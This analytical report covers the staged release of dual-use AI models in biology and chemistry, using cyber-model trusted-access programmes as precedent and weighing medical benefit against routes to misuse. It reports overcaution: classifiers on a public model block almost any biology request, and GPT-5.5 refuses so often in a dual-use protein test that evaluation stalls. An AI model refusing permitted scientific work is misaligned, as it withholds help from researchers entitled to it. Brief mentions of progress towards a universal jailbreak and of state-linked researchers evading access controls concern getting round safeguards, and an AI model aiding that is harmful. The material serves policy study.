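# Staged release of dual-use AI models in biology and chemistry

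## What staged release means and how cyber models set the pattern

Staged release means opening an AI model to successively wider groups of users, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. A developer might start with a few dozen vetted organisations, watch what they do with the model, and strengthen the safeguards before offering it to everyone. Staged release matters most for dual-use models, which help with legitimate work, such as making vaccines, but could also help someone cause serious harm. In 2026 the leading AI companies staged the release of models that were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. They now do much the same with models that are strong in biology and chemistry.

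Whether a developer can stage a release depends on where the model is stored. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers called model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot see this or recall the copy. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's computers and users send it requests, usually through a programming interface (API). The developer can then log or refuse requests, close accounts, and widen or narrow the audience from one day to the next.

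Companies usually offer a hosted dual-use model in two forms. The public tier is open to anyone and has safeguards. Trusted access is restricted to people or organisations that have passed checks, and often comes with some safeguards switched off. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, calls this managed access. The main safeguard on the public tier is generally a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks dangerous ones. A "jailbreak" is a trick that gets past a model's safeguards.

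Staged release is meant to prevent harm that comes through uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other resources available to them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes uplift as help that malicious actors could not have got elsewhere, for instance from a search engine. Uplift therefore depends on the user. A model that only repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook, and a model that saves a specialist months of work may be useless to a beginner who cannot carry out its advice.

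### From GPT-2 to trusted access

The term "staged release" goes back to GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs of text. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but declined to release the full version because it feared malicious uses. It published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), came out in November. OpenAI described the steps as conditional. Six months after the announcement, it wrote that it planned to release the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version half that size, could change the plan.

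Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction to the staged release of GPT-2 among academics who work on language as largely negative. Some of them held that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The sceptics look right in hindsight about the danger of GPT-2, but the procedure also had a weakness that had little to do with how dangerous the model was. OpenAI released larger versions of the model in stages, rather than gradually widening the circle of users, and it handed out the weights at every step. If the August version had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could have held back the next one but could have done nothing about the copies already in circulation.

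Hosted access removed that weakness. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API in 2020, and from then on a company could stage a release by choosing which users got access. The procedures for doing this in a dangerous field took longer to develop. OpenAI says it began evaluating its models' hacking ability in 2023 and added safeguards specific to cyber misuse in 2025. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, which verified the identity of individual security workers and gave a few organisations more permissive models.

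### The cyber releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic said its hacking ability came from its broader skill at reading and modifying complex software. It had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). Anthropic gave access to a closed group under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits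 so that the partners could afford to run the model over large bodies of code.

Anthropic delayed the release to give the maintainers of widely used software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Willison, an independent developer with no stake in the decision, thought that was a good enough reason.

OpenAI responded a week later, on 14 April, with a different design. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with further training for security work and a lower tendency to refuse it. Ordinary GPT-5.4 was already on sale with safeguards, and OpenAI restricted only the permissive variant. It started with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and set no date for opening the variant to everyone. It planned to expand the wider programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds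 of teams, in tiers, with GPT-5.4-Cyber reserved for the highest tier. Anthropic had picked its partners, but OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and automated identity checks because it considered it neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the next variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview on 7 May, two weeks after the general release of GPT-5.5.

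Anthropic meanwhile added about 150 organisations to its first group of roughly 50 partners, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June. The new organisations were in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. The first group had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic did not say there how many of these the partners had fixed, but it said that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. It also expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which would limit how long the head start could last.

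In the same announcement, Anthropic said that general release would need strong and precise safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Seven days later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had gone from judging no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version.

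The two June announcements are more consistent than they first appear, because Anthropic had accepted safeguards that were strong but imprecise. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the upgraded version that went to the Glasswing partners on the same day. On the public tier, classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, about biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities into a rival system, and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers were stricter than it would like and caught harmless requests, though more than 95% of sessions never triggered them. As evidence of the safeguards' strength, it reported that outside testers in a reward scheme had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial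 test.

So the public waited nine weeks for a Mythos-class model. During that time the partners searched their code and Anthropic built its classifiers, and the second of these seems to have decided the date, since nothing in the release announcement made it depend on how much patching the partners had finished. (A US government order took both models offline three days after the launch; access later returned.)

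Fable 5's safeguards restricted biologists more than most users. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons, but with Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. The newsletter *Five Things* (2026) collected complaints from scientists who found that almost any mention of their field triggered the switch. In response, Anthropic extended staged release from software to biology through a second trusted access programme, in which a small number of life scientists would use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards left on.

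Google's staged release came last. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September, with more than 650 partners taking part. The program gave a specialised cyber model to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of core technology. Flynn described its purpose as an "adaptation window" in which defenders could harden their systems. The conditions in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* include background checks on each organisation, use by internal security teams only, tracking of which employees use the model, and a ban on passing access to others.

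On 30 September Google announced its most powerful general model, Gemini 4 Argon, but at first let only vetted cybersecurity experts use it, while the US government received early access and Google gathered feedback from testers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, reported that subscribers to the most expensive plan would get access next, "soon", with no firm date. Reuters' *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* (2026) reported that Google released Argon to developers, businesses and two tiers of subscribers on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement, and said it would admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind, where vetted defenders get Argon without its cyber guardrails.

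Thirteen days is enough to collect testers' reports and adjust a classifier. It is hardly enough for a hospital network or a power company to repair much, although Fairwind partners had been using the earlier cyber model for nearly six weeks by 13 October. Reuters noted that Google was trying to regain ground on its rivals after months of delays. Nobody outside the company can tell whether this competition shortened the wait, and no outside body had to agree that it was long enough.

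The restricted tier remained after the public got a version. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described offering the model of that name to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists, while everyone else got the same underlying model, with safeguards, as Fable 5.2. In practice the companies have built two permanent tiers and admit more users to the upper one over time, although "staged" suggests that everyone eventually gets the same access.

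### Where the comparison with biology holds and where it breaks

Some lessons from cyber models apply directly to biology and chemistry. The same request can come from a professional doing useful work or from someone planning harm, so a developer learns more from knowing who is asking than from reading the question. Dangerous skills also emerge as models become more capable in general. For example, Anthropic's models outperformed specialised protein models at one difficult step in designing the viral shells that carry gene therapies, even though Anthropic had not trained them for that step. Finally, any head start ends when a less careful competitor catches up.

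A model with hacking skills can find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and run that code, all inside a computer. But in biology, somebody has to obtain materials and equipment and then make the work succeed in a laboratory. Those steps take time and give suppliers, colleagues and the authorities some chance to notice.

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch. When a maintainer fixes a software flaw, the fix can reach millions of machines in days. Vaccines and drugs, the nearest substitutes, take far longer to develop and deliver. A pathogen also copies itself, so one successful attack can spread well beyond its first victims.

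The Glasswing partners maintained the code that attackers would target, so each flaw they fixed during the restricted period made the later public release a little safer. The first users of a restricted biology model, by contrast, are mostly researchers looking for treatments. Anthropic said its biology programme aims to speed up biomedical research and discover therapies. That is a good reason to grant access, but designing a better drug does not protect the public from the next group of users. A developer that wants a restricted biology release to make the later public release safer would have to deliberately admit people who build defences.

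SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, draws the parallel most fully in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* (August 2026). The paper credits Project Glasswing with giving defenders time through early access for companies and government agencies, but considers this success accidental because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. SecureBio expects governments to handle a "Bio Mythos" moment, when a model becomes dangerously capable in biology, worse than they handled Mythos. Security experts had spent years describing the milestones a model would pass before it became useful in real attacks, whereas biologists have no comparable agreement on what should count as dangerous. Because harm requires physical work, SecureBio expects uplift to range from marginal to serious, with no single clear line. It therefore wants three things in place beforehand: independent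 evaluators with proper access to models, standard tests, and a default rule that unverified users do not get advanced biological capabilities.

SecureBio cites its Bio Capabilities Index as evidence that the moment is approaching. The index combines a model's results on several tests into one score. The tests include troubleshooting laboratory work and writing code to run laboratory machines. Scores have risen steadily across generations of models. Some newer models score lower than their predecessors, but SecureBio attributes this to added safeguards that make them refuse risky questions. It finds that the trend is still upward even when those refusals count against the models.

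A reader who commented under the essay agreed that waiting for a crisis would be a mistake, but pointed out that the index adds up tests done on a computer, while biological threats have to take shape in "messy, physical labs". The reader asked how anyone would show that a higher score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and not just better at passing AI tests.

The objection is a sound criticism of the index but a weaker argument against restricting access. A rising score shows that models know more and reason better about biology, but SecureBio's own point about physical execution is a reason to doubt that harm rises at the same rate. The commenter had non-experts in mind, while Anthropic named well-resourced malicious actors as a concern when it explained the broad blocks on Fable 5. People with a working laboratory and trained staff can supply much of the physical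 skill that a test on a computer leaves out. Anthropic also acted without waiting for a laboratory result. It restricted most of biology because, it wrote, it was "no longer certain" its narrower blocks were enough.

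## Which biology and chemistry models exist and which are likely to follow

Anthropic placed its biology restrictions on a general-purpose model, Fable 5. OpenAI built a separate model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind, and limited it to trusted access. Developers should decide which models to release in stages based on which ones have dangerous capabilities. Four kinds of system now have some dangerous capabilities: general language models, biology-tuned models, specialist design tools, and agents that operate those tools.

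### The four kinds of system

General language models such as GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini are trained on huge amounts of text and code and produce more of both, such as a literature summary, an experiment plan or a script to analyse results. Their developers did not build them specifically for biology, but they can answer many biology questions. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored the human experts on its tests of biology knowledge.

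A biology-tuned model is a general language model with further training for the life sciences. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, though it should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon. Like GPT-5.5, it produces text and code.

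Specialist design tools learn from biological or chemical data instead of ordinary text. A protein tool, for example, trains on known proteins until it can predict which chains of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) fold into which shapes. *Latent-X* (2025) describes a tool that designs binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The user specifies a target protein and where on its surface the binder should attach, and the model generates the binder's three-dimensional atomic structure and amino acid sequence together. Other software filters the candidates, and a laboratory makes and tests those that remain. The hit rate is the share of tested candidates that bind. NVIDIA's *Proteina-Complexa*, another binder tool, reached a hit rate of 63.5% against one target.

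These tools far outnumber leading language models. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, catalogues 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, including the leading language models. About half are tools for designing proteins and small molecules. Universities built most of the models, and few developers restrict access. The code needed to run the model is available for 58% of them and open weights for 23%, while only 3.8% are available solely through an API. Epoch AI found documented safeguards on 95% of the leading language models but on only 1.4% of the rest. The figures are approximate because a language model extracted most of the entries from published papers, but Epoch AI checked every reported safeguard by hand.

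Staged release therefore comes too late for many existing design tools, because their weights are already in circulation. About one in five models in the catalogue is adapted from an earlier one, and 58 derive from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Open tools also keep improving. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025, is about ten times faster than its predecessor, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts. Some companies, such as Isomorphic Labs and Nabla, keep their latest models entirely in-house.

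Until recently, only people with some training in computational biology could make much use of a design tool, but agents are changing that. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) measured how much of a protein designer's job an agent could do. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview each received a list of target proteins, a cloud computing budget and a prompt of about 16,000 words. They read up on each target, chose where a binder should attach, and installed and ran open-source design tools, with no human taking part in the design decisions. After 24 to 48 hours, they returned 30 ranked designs per target.

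Two outside laboratories then made and tested the designs. One of them, Adaptyv, confirmed that it did not know which Claude model had designed which protein. One of the 16 targets gave no usable measurements. Of the 1,320 designs for the other 15 targets, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%, and the agents found binders for 14 of those targets. An open competition on one of the targets had produced 9 binders from 245 designs, whereas Claude produced 28 from 90.

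Some of the expertise came from the prompt, about a third of which was scientific guidance of the kind an experienced designer would have. The rest explained how to manage the budget, delegate work and check results. But Anthropic published the prompts, so later users do not have to write their own. Attaching one protein to another is also a fairly contained problem, so success at it is weak evidence that an agent could handle more complicated biology.

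Agents can also direct laboratory machines. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where the model proposed experiments, received the results and planned the next round. The run covered 36,000 experiments, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported a 40% reduction in protein production costs. However, experts told NTI that such laboratories can automate only specific workflows and cannot yet match the range of a human researcher.

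The four kinds of model are starting to overlap. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, an earlier language model trained largely on protein data, which generates protein sequences with requested properties. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* announced that the company's general models can design protein structures and sequences through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests gave evidence of binding on five targets.

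### GPT-Rosalind, from preview to worldwide access

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 as a research preview for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the first users. On 29 May the company extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence, under a programme it described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

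Version 5.5 followed on 3 June, when OpenAI also began extending access to eligible organisations outside the United States (*Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, 2026). On 11 September it ended the research preview and made the model available worldwide, still only to organisations that pass its checks. It introduced sponsored access for university laboratories on 15 October (*Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*) and published safety documentation for the next version on 30 October (*GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*, 2026).

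Access expanded steadily for six months, but neither the June announcement nor the September notice cited anything OpenAI had learned from earlier users as a reason for admitting more.

To show how useful version 5.5 is for research, OpenAI compared it with plain GPT-5.5 on four tests, separate from its tests for dangerous abilities:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points |
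|---|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Answer realistic research questions written by scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% | 4.6 |
| MedChemBench | Solve problems in turning molecules into drugs | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 |
| GeneBench | Carry out long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 |
| Labwork Bench | Link changes in a laboratory procedure to their results | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 |

The tuned model also produced fewer tokens, the units of text in which companies measure and price a model's output, on three of the tests. On GeneBench it produced 31% fewer.

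For a test of the April version, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences for two tasks, predicting what a sequence does and generating new sequences. OpenAI compared the model with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The model ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and at around the 84th on generation, though OpenAI counted only the best of ten submissions. The comparison shows that a language model can compete with specialists at this work. It doesn't show how much the tuning contributed, because OpenAI's announcement gave no score for an untuned model on the same tasks.

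### What the small gaps imply

On each of the four tests, GPT-5.5 reached between 88% and 94% of the tuned model's score. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, said that GPT-Rosalind brings deeper knowledge of biochemistry to interpreting results but that the workflows "will run well with GPT-5.5" (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*). All users can also install the plugins that connect OpenAI's models to scientific databases and software.

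Anthropic's protein experiment supports the same conclusion. When each model designed against all the targets in one session, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, had a hit rate of 26.7%. Opus 4.8, which answers the public's biology requests when Fable 5's classifiers divert them, had a hit rate of 22.6%.

If general models already have most of the ability, a developer that stages the release of only its dedicated biology model leaves much of the risk in place. Someone denied access to GPT-Rosalind could use GPT-5.5 instead and lose a few points of performance. OpenAI puts both models in the same risk category for biology and chemistry, "High", and GPT-5.5 has its own safeguards. But those safeguards have to work against every user, including people who would never have applied for trusted access.

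There is a good case that the averages understate the difference. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, describe how OpenAI built that test with outside scientists. Each of its 750 tasks has a marking scheme with about 25 criteria on average, and a model passes a task if it earns at least 70% of the points. By average score, GPT-Rosalind led GPT-5.5 by 57.6% to 51.9%, a gap much like the one in the system card. By tasks passed, it led by 36.1% to 25.7%, so it completed about 40% more of them. A modest rise in the average had lifted many answers over the line between partly right and good enough to use. (The system card's 63.4% is evidently closer to an average score than to a share of tasks completed, although OpenAI labels it a pass rate.)

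Small advantages also multiply when a project has many steps. OpenAI similarly notes in the system card that errors compound and one weak step can hold back a whole project. As a rough illustration, suppose a project needs ten steps in a row to succeed, and each step succeeds as often as a model answers correctly on Labwork Bench. The tuned model would finish about 1% of such projects and GPT-5.5 about 0.3%. Real steps are not independent, and people can repeat failed steps, so the real difference would probably be less than threefold.

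Liu and colleagues found that the tuned model improved most on the marking-scheme items that tested explaining mechanisms, designing experiments, and criticising or validating results. It did almost no better than GPT-5.5 on items that required an exact product, such as a genetic sequence. A user who needs a sequence would still turn to a specialist tool, many of which are open. The tuned model adds better judgement about which tool to run and how to interpret the output, which inexperienced users of those tools lack.

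These results also have weaknesses. OpenAI built the test and GPT-5.5 graded the answers, though outside experts wrote and checked the marking schemes. OpenAI compared its models with Google's and xAI's but left out Claude.

Refusals probably matter more than any of the scores. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to answer advanced biology questions that GPT-5.5 may refuse, and it relies on vetting the users instead. LifeSciBench is a poor measure of how much this matters because its developers excluded or restricted hazardous content. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 is more informative. In one test, the model had to carry out parts of a dual-use protein design project with specialist tools. When it complied, it performed about as well as other leading models, but it refused so often that SecureBio could do little further analysis.

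GPT-Rosalind therefore differs from GPT-5.5 largely in answering requests that GPT-5.5 refuses. GPT-5.5 has most of the same knowledge, but safeguards keep it from the public. A developer in this position must decide how to release the general model and whether to remove its refusals for selected users. The first decision deserves at least as much care as the second because it affects far more people.

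Private data could widen the gap. Isomorphic Labs attributes much of the improvement in its latest drug design system to data and methods it has not published, and Boltz, another developer of biology models, has agreed to train models on Pfizer's data. NTI also found that purpose-built tools still beat large general biology models on specific tasks. If the best results come to depend on data that only a few companies hold, a restricted model could offer abilities that no public model has, and outsiders would know less about what it could do.

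### What companies and governments are building

The steady rise in SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index is the clearest evidence of where capabilities are heading. SecureBio's dashboard for the index covers more than three years of models from nine companies and over a dozen measures. The index uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability from all the results together. This puts models on one scale even if they did not all take the same tests. SecureBio reports that leading models have outscored human experts. Cai notes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that scores are also rising on tests that SecureBio did not develop.

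This kind of index becomes less informative as models approach perfect scores on the tests behind it, and SecureBio watches for that. Developers are already adding harder tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes tasks that OpenAI tried out for GPT-6.2, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments and running a simulated laboratory.

The companies are also investing in biology directly. Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, an AI drug discovery startup, and in June 2026 began a programme to develop drugs for diseases the pharmaceutical industry neglects. In September it opened its own wet laboratory, where people handle real biological material, in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Claude will control robots there. Anthropic has developed a standard that lets Claude operate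 laboratory equipment, and outside research institutes are testing it. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model achieved a 50% hit rate in a protein binder test, against the usual 10% to 15%, although the test covered only 12 molecules.

OpenAI may be splitting its range of models further. A second model name, gpt-rosalind-discovery, appeared on its price list in October at the same price as the existing research model. BioTender (2026), in *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药*, found no official explanation of what it is. Judging only by the name, it may be meant for drug discovery.

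The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a nonprofit, has acquired EvolutionaryScale, a developer of protein models, and reorganised its research around AI. Biohub is also a partner in the US government's main effort, the Bio Genesis Mission, run by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency. *NIH Launches Bio Genesis Mission to Build SI-Ready Data for Predictive Models* (7 October 2026) describes how the NIH will pool biomedical datasets with Biohub, the Department of Energy and others so that researchers can train models of living cells. The aim is a "universal cell model" that predicts how any cell responds to a drug or other intervention, which would let scientists try many experiments on a computer first.

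No such model exists yet. NIH acknowledged that training one would require measuring many more cell types and conditions than scientists have studied, at a scale and speed beyond current instruments. The agency has started a data programme, which still matters for staged release because NIH wants the resources to serve the broader scientific community, and many groups could use the data to train models outside any one developer's control.

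The forecasts in NTI's review come from expert interviews that ended around the beginning of April 2026. The experts expected language models and design tools to improve steadily over the following 6 to 18 months, and agents to become more closely linked to laboratories. Developments since then fit that forecast and may be happening faster than expected. The review described the months before the forecast as a period of refinement, and by August Claude was running whole protein design campaigns without human decisions.

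The experts thought the most important change over two to five years would be "lab-in-the-loop" models, in which a model designs molecules, machines make and test them, and the results go straight into training the next version of the model. They warned that the gains could compound quickly and be hard to reverse, and that such systems might remove the need for skilled laboratory workers. Most of the parts exist separately. OpenAI has connected a model to an automated laboratory, and Anthropic now has a laboratory of its own. Neither company has shown a system that retrains itself on its own experiments across a wide range of biology. Today's automated laboratories can do only a narrow range of work, which is a reason to expect such systems closer to five years than two.

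A nearer and more certain prospect is that separate biology models will matter less. GPT-6 can already design proteins, and Anthropic offers life scientists its general model with some safeguards removed. If that continues, developers will increasingly have to stage the release of combinations of a general model, the tools it can run and the refusals they have switched off.

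## Weighing medical benefit against misuse

A developer deciding how widely to release a biology model has to compare options such as opening it to everyone or limiting it to vetted laboratories. Opening it adds only the medical benefit and the danger that come from users the limit would have excluded. AI's total benefit to medicine is the wrong figure for this comparison, because much of it would continue under either option. Both the added benefit and the added danger are hard to estimate, but drug trials have begun to produce figures on the benefit.

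### What AI has contributed to medicine so far

By October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any AI-discovered drug, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reported that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients by week 16 of a large trial, compared with 13.9% for an existing drug. The FDA should decide whether to approve it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

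AI may deserve only part of the credit for zasocitinib. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the compound, combined physics simulations with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that biologists already knew. The company's head of research objects to calling zasocitinib, which Nimbus identified in 2020, the "first AI-approved drug".

Rentosertib is a stronger example of AI's medical benefit, because Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported an average gain of 98.4 ml in lung capacity at the top dose, while patients on placebo lost 20.3 ml. But the trial was small, and AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*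 gave a margin of error for the placebo group from a loss of 116 ml to a gain of 76 ml. It also described the quality-of-life results as largely inconclusive.

Rentosertib also shows that AI mainly speeds up the early stage of drug development. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from target to approval. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reported that Insilico identified its target at the end of 2019 and hopes for approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years later. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that AI can get it from nothing to a candidate drug in 9 to 18 months, but "after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic". BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reported that this early stage took 12 to 18 months for 22 Insilico candidates, compared with the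 usual two and a half to four years. AI therefore saved the company roughly one to three years per drug.

The later stages of drug development take as long as before. Insilico's final trial will follow 320 patients for a year each, and the company has allowed more than two years just to recruit them. Across the industry, IQVIA (2026), a health data company, found that development times had lengthened to match the slowest point of the past decade. There is little sign that manufacturing has become faster either. GPT-5's savings on protein production were a laboratory result, and a company still has to build a production line and prove that every batch is the same.

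AI might help more by reducing the number of drugs that fail. Phase 1 trials check a drug's safety in a small group, Phase 2 trials test whether it seems to work in patients, and Phase 3 trials confirm this in a much larger group. ProMarket described a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules, in which 80% to 90% passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, however, only 40% passed, the usual rate for drugs. At those rates, about 34 of every 100 AI-discovered candidates would reach Phase 3, compared with 20 of every 100 others.

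IQVIA found a similar Phase 1 success rate, 75%, for AI-enabled programmes at small companies. BioSpace gave a lower industry average for Phase 2, 29%, which would mean AI raises success rates at that stage too, but the analysis it cited covered only ten completed trials. The figures so far suggest that AI is better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at working out which targets a drug should act on to cure a disease.

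Protein design has produced stronger results in the laboratory. Apart from Claude's binders, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) lists binders from Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo that attached 3 to 300 times more strongly than earlier designs across seven targets. It also lists a set of AI-generated antimicrobial molecules, 97% of which worked in tests. Generate Biomedicines used AI to optimise an antibody for severe asthma that patients would need only every six months. The company is now running two Phase 3 trials of it, each planned for 786 people, and expects results around the end of 2028.

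The evidence on vaccines is much more limited. Chan and colleagues describe researchers using a protein model to stabilise a surface protein from H5N1 bird flu, and laboratory tests confirmed the result. Stable surface proteins make good vaccine ingredients, but this one is still far from being a tested vaccine.

Almost all of these results came from specialist design tools or companies' private systems, and the drugs now in late trials predate GPT-Rosalind and Mythos. Those models have produced results in the laboratory but not in patients. A drug that a laboratory starts designing with one of them today would probably reach the market in the second half of the 2030s. Anyone weighing their release now has to guess at the benefit from early-stage evidence.

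### Three routes to harm

AI could contribute to a biological disaster by giving a lone attacker new skills, by speeding up a skilled group or a state weapons programme, or by increasing the amount of legitimate work in which accidents can happen. Restricted access reduces the first risk much more than the other two.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of deaths from attacks by lone individuals. Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance. His model multiplies six quantities: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would get past the authorities, how many would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would become an epidemic, and the number of people an epidemic would kill. He then asked what would happen if AI enabled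 an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and helped them plan an attack.

In a hypothetical scenario with no new safeguards, the estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rose from 0.15% to about 1%, or 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and estimated a somewhat smaller rise, from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had seen Righetti's reasoning first, so their agreement is not fully independent. Chan and colleagues conclude that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting but are still limited by their laboratory skill, which fits the trials with novices so far.

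Lone attackers are the people access checks are most likely to stop, since few of them could pass as a legitimate laboratory. But the checks only help if the attacker cannot get the same assistance from the public tier or an open design tool.

Skilled groups and state programmes already have much of the necessary knowledge, and AI mostly saves them time. Chan and colleagues expect such groups to gain less in relative terms, but point out that even a modest improvement could matter more when a programme has specialist staff, private data and good laboratories. Righetti left these groups out of his model partly because some could plausibly succeed without AI.

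Anthropic has published some evidence about this kind of user. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the company disrupted five cases between December and August in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. Two of the cases involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them. Anthropic concluded that state-linked researchers "routinely evade our access controls", but it did not take the cases as a sign that an attack was imminent.

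Stricter checks would make that evasion slower and more expensive, but a state could still set up a respectable front organisation, recruit someone inside an approved laboratory, or run its own model. Developers should therefore not count on restriction to do much more than delay a determined state.

Accidents can happen without a malicious user. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments at a faster pace, so the total number of accidents may rise even if each experiment is as safe as before. It raises particular concern about "gray zone" laboratories, such as those run by hobbyists and poorly funded newcomers, who mean no harm but work at the edges of normal safety rules. Most laboratory accidents do little damage, but a few could be serious.

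Checking a user's identity and intentions does not prevent accidents, because an honest laboratory can still be careless. GovAI therefore proposes that developers require proof of biosafety standards before granting access to high-risk models. This requirement could reach US laboratories that the government mostly does not oversee, since CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk* found that US research oversight applies mainly to federally funded work. GovAI also proposes that automated laboratories pause experiments under predefined conditions until someone has reviewed them.

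### A break-even calculation

Harvard's Belfer Center describes the civilian benefits of AI in biology as substantial and the security risk as "equally severe". That judgement is too general to settle how widely a company should release a particular model. A simple calculation shows which facts the decision depends on, although it cannot settle the question either.

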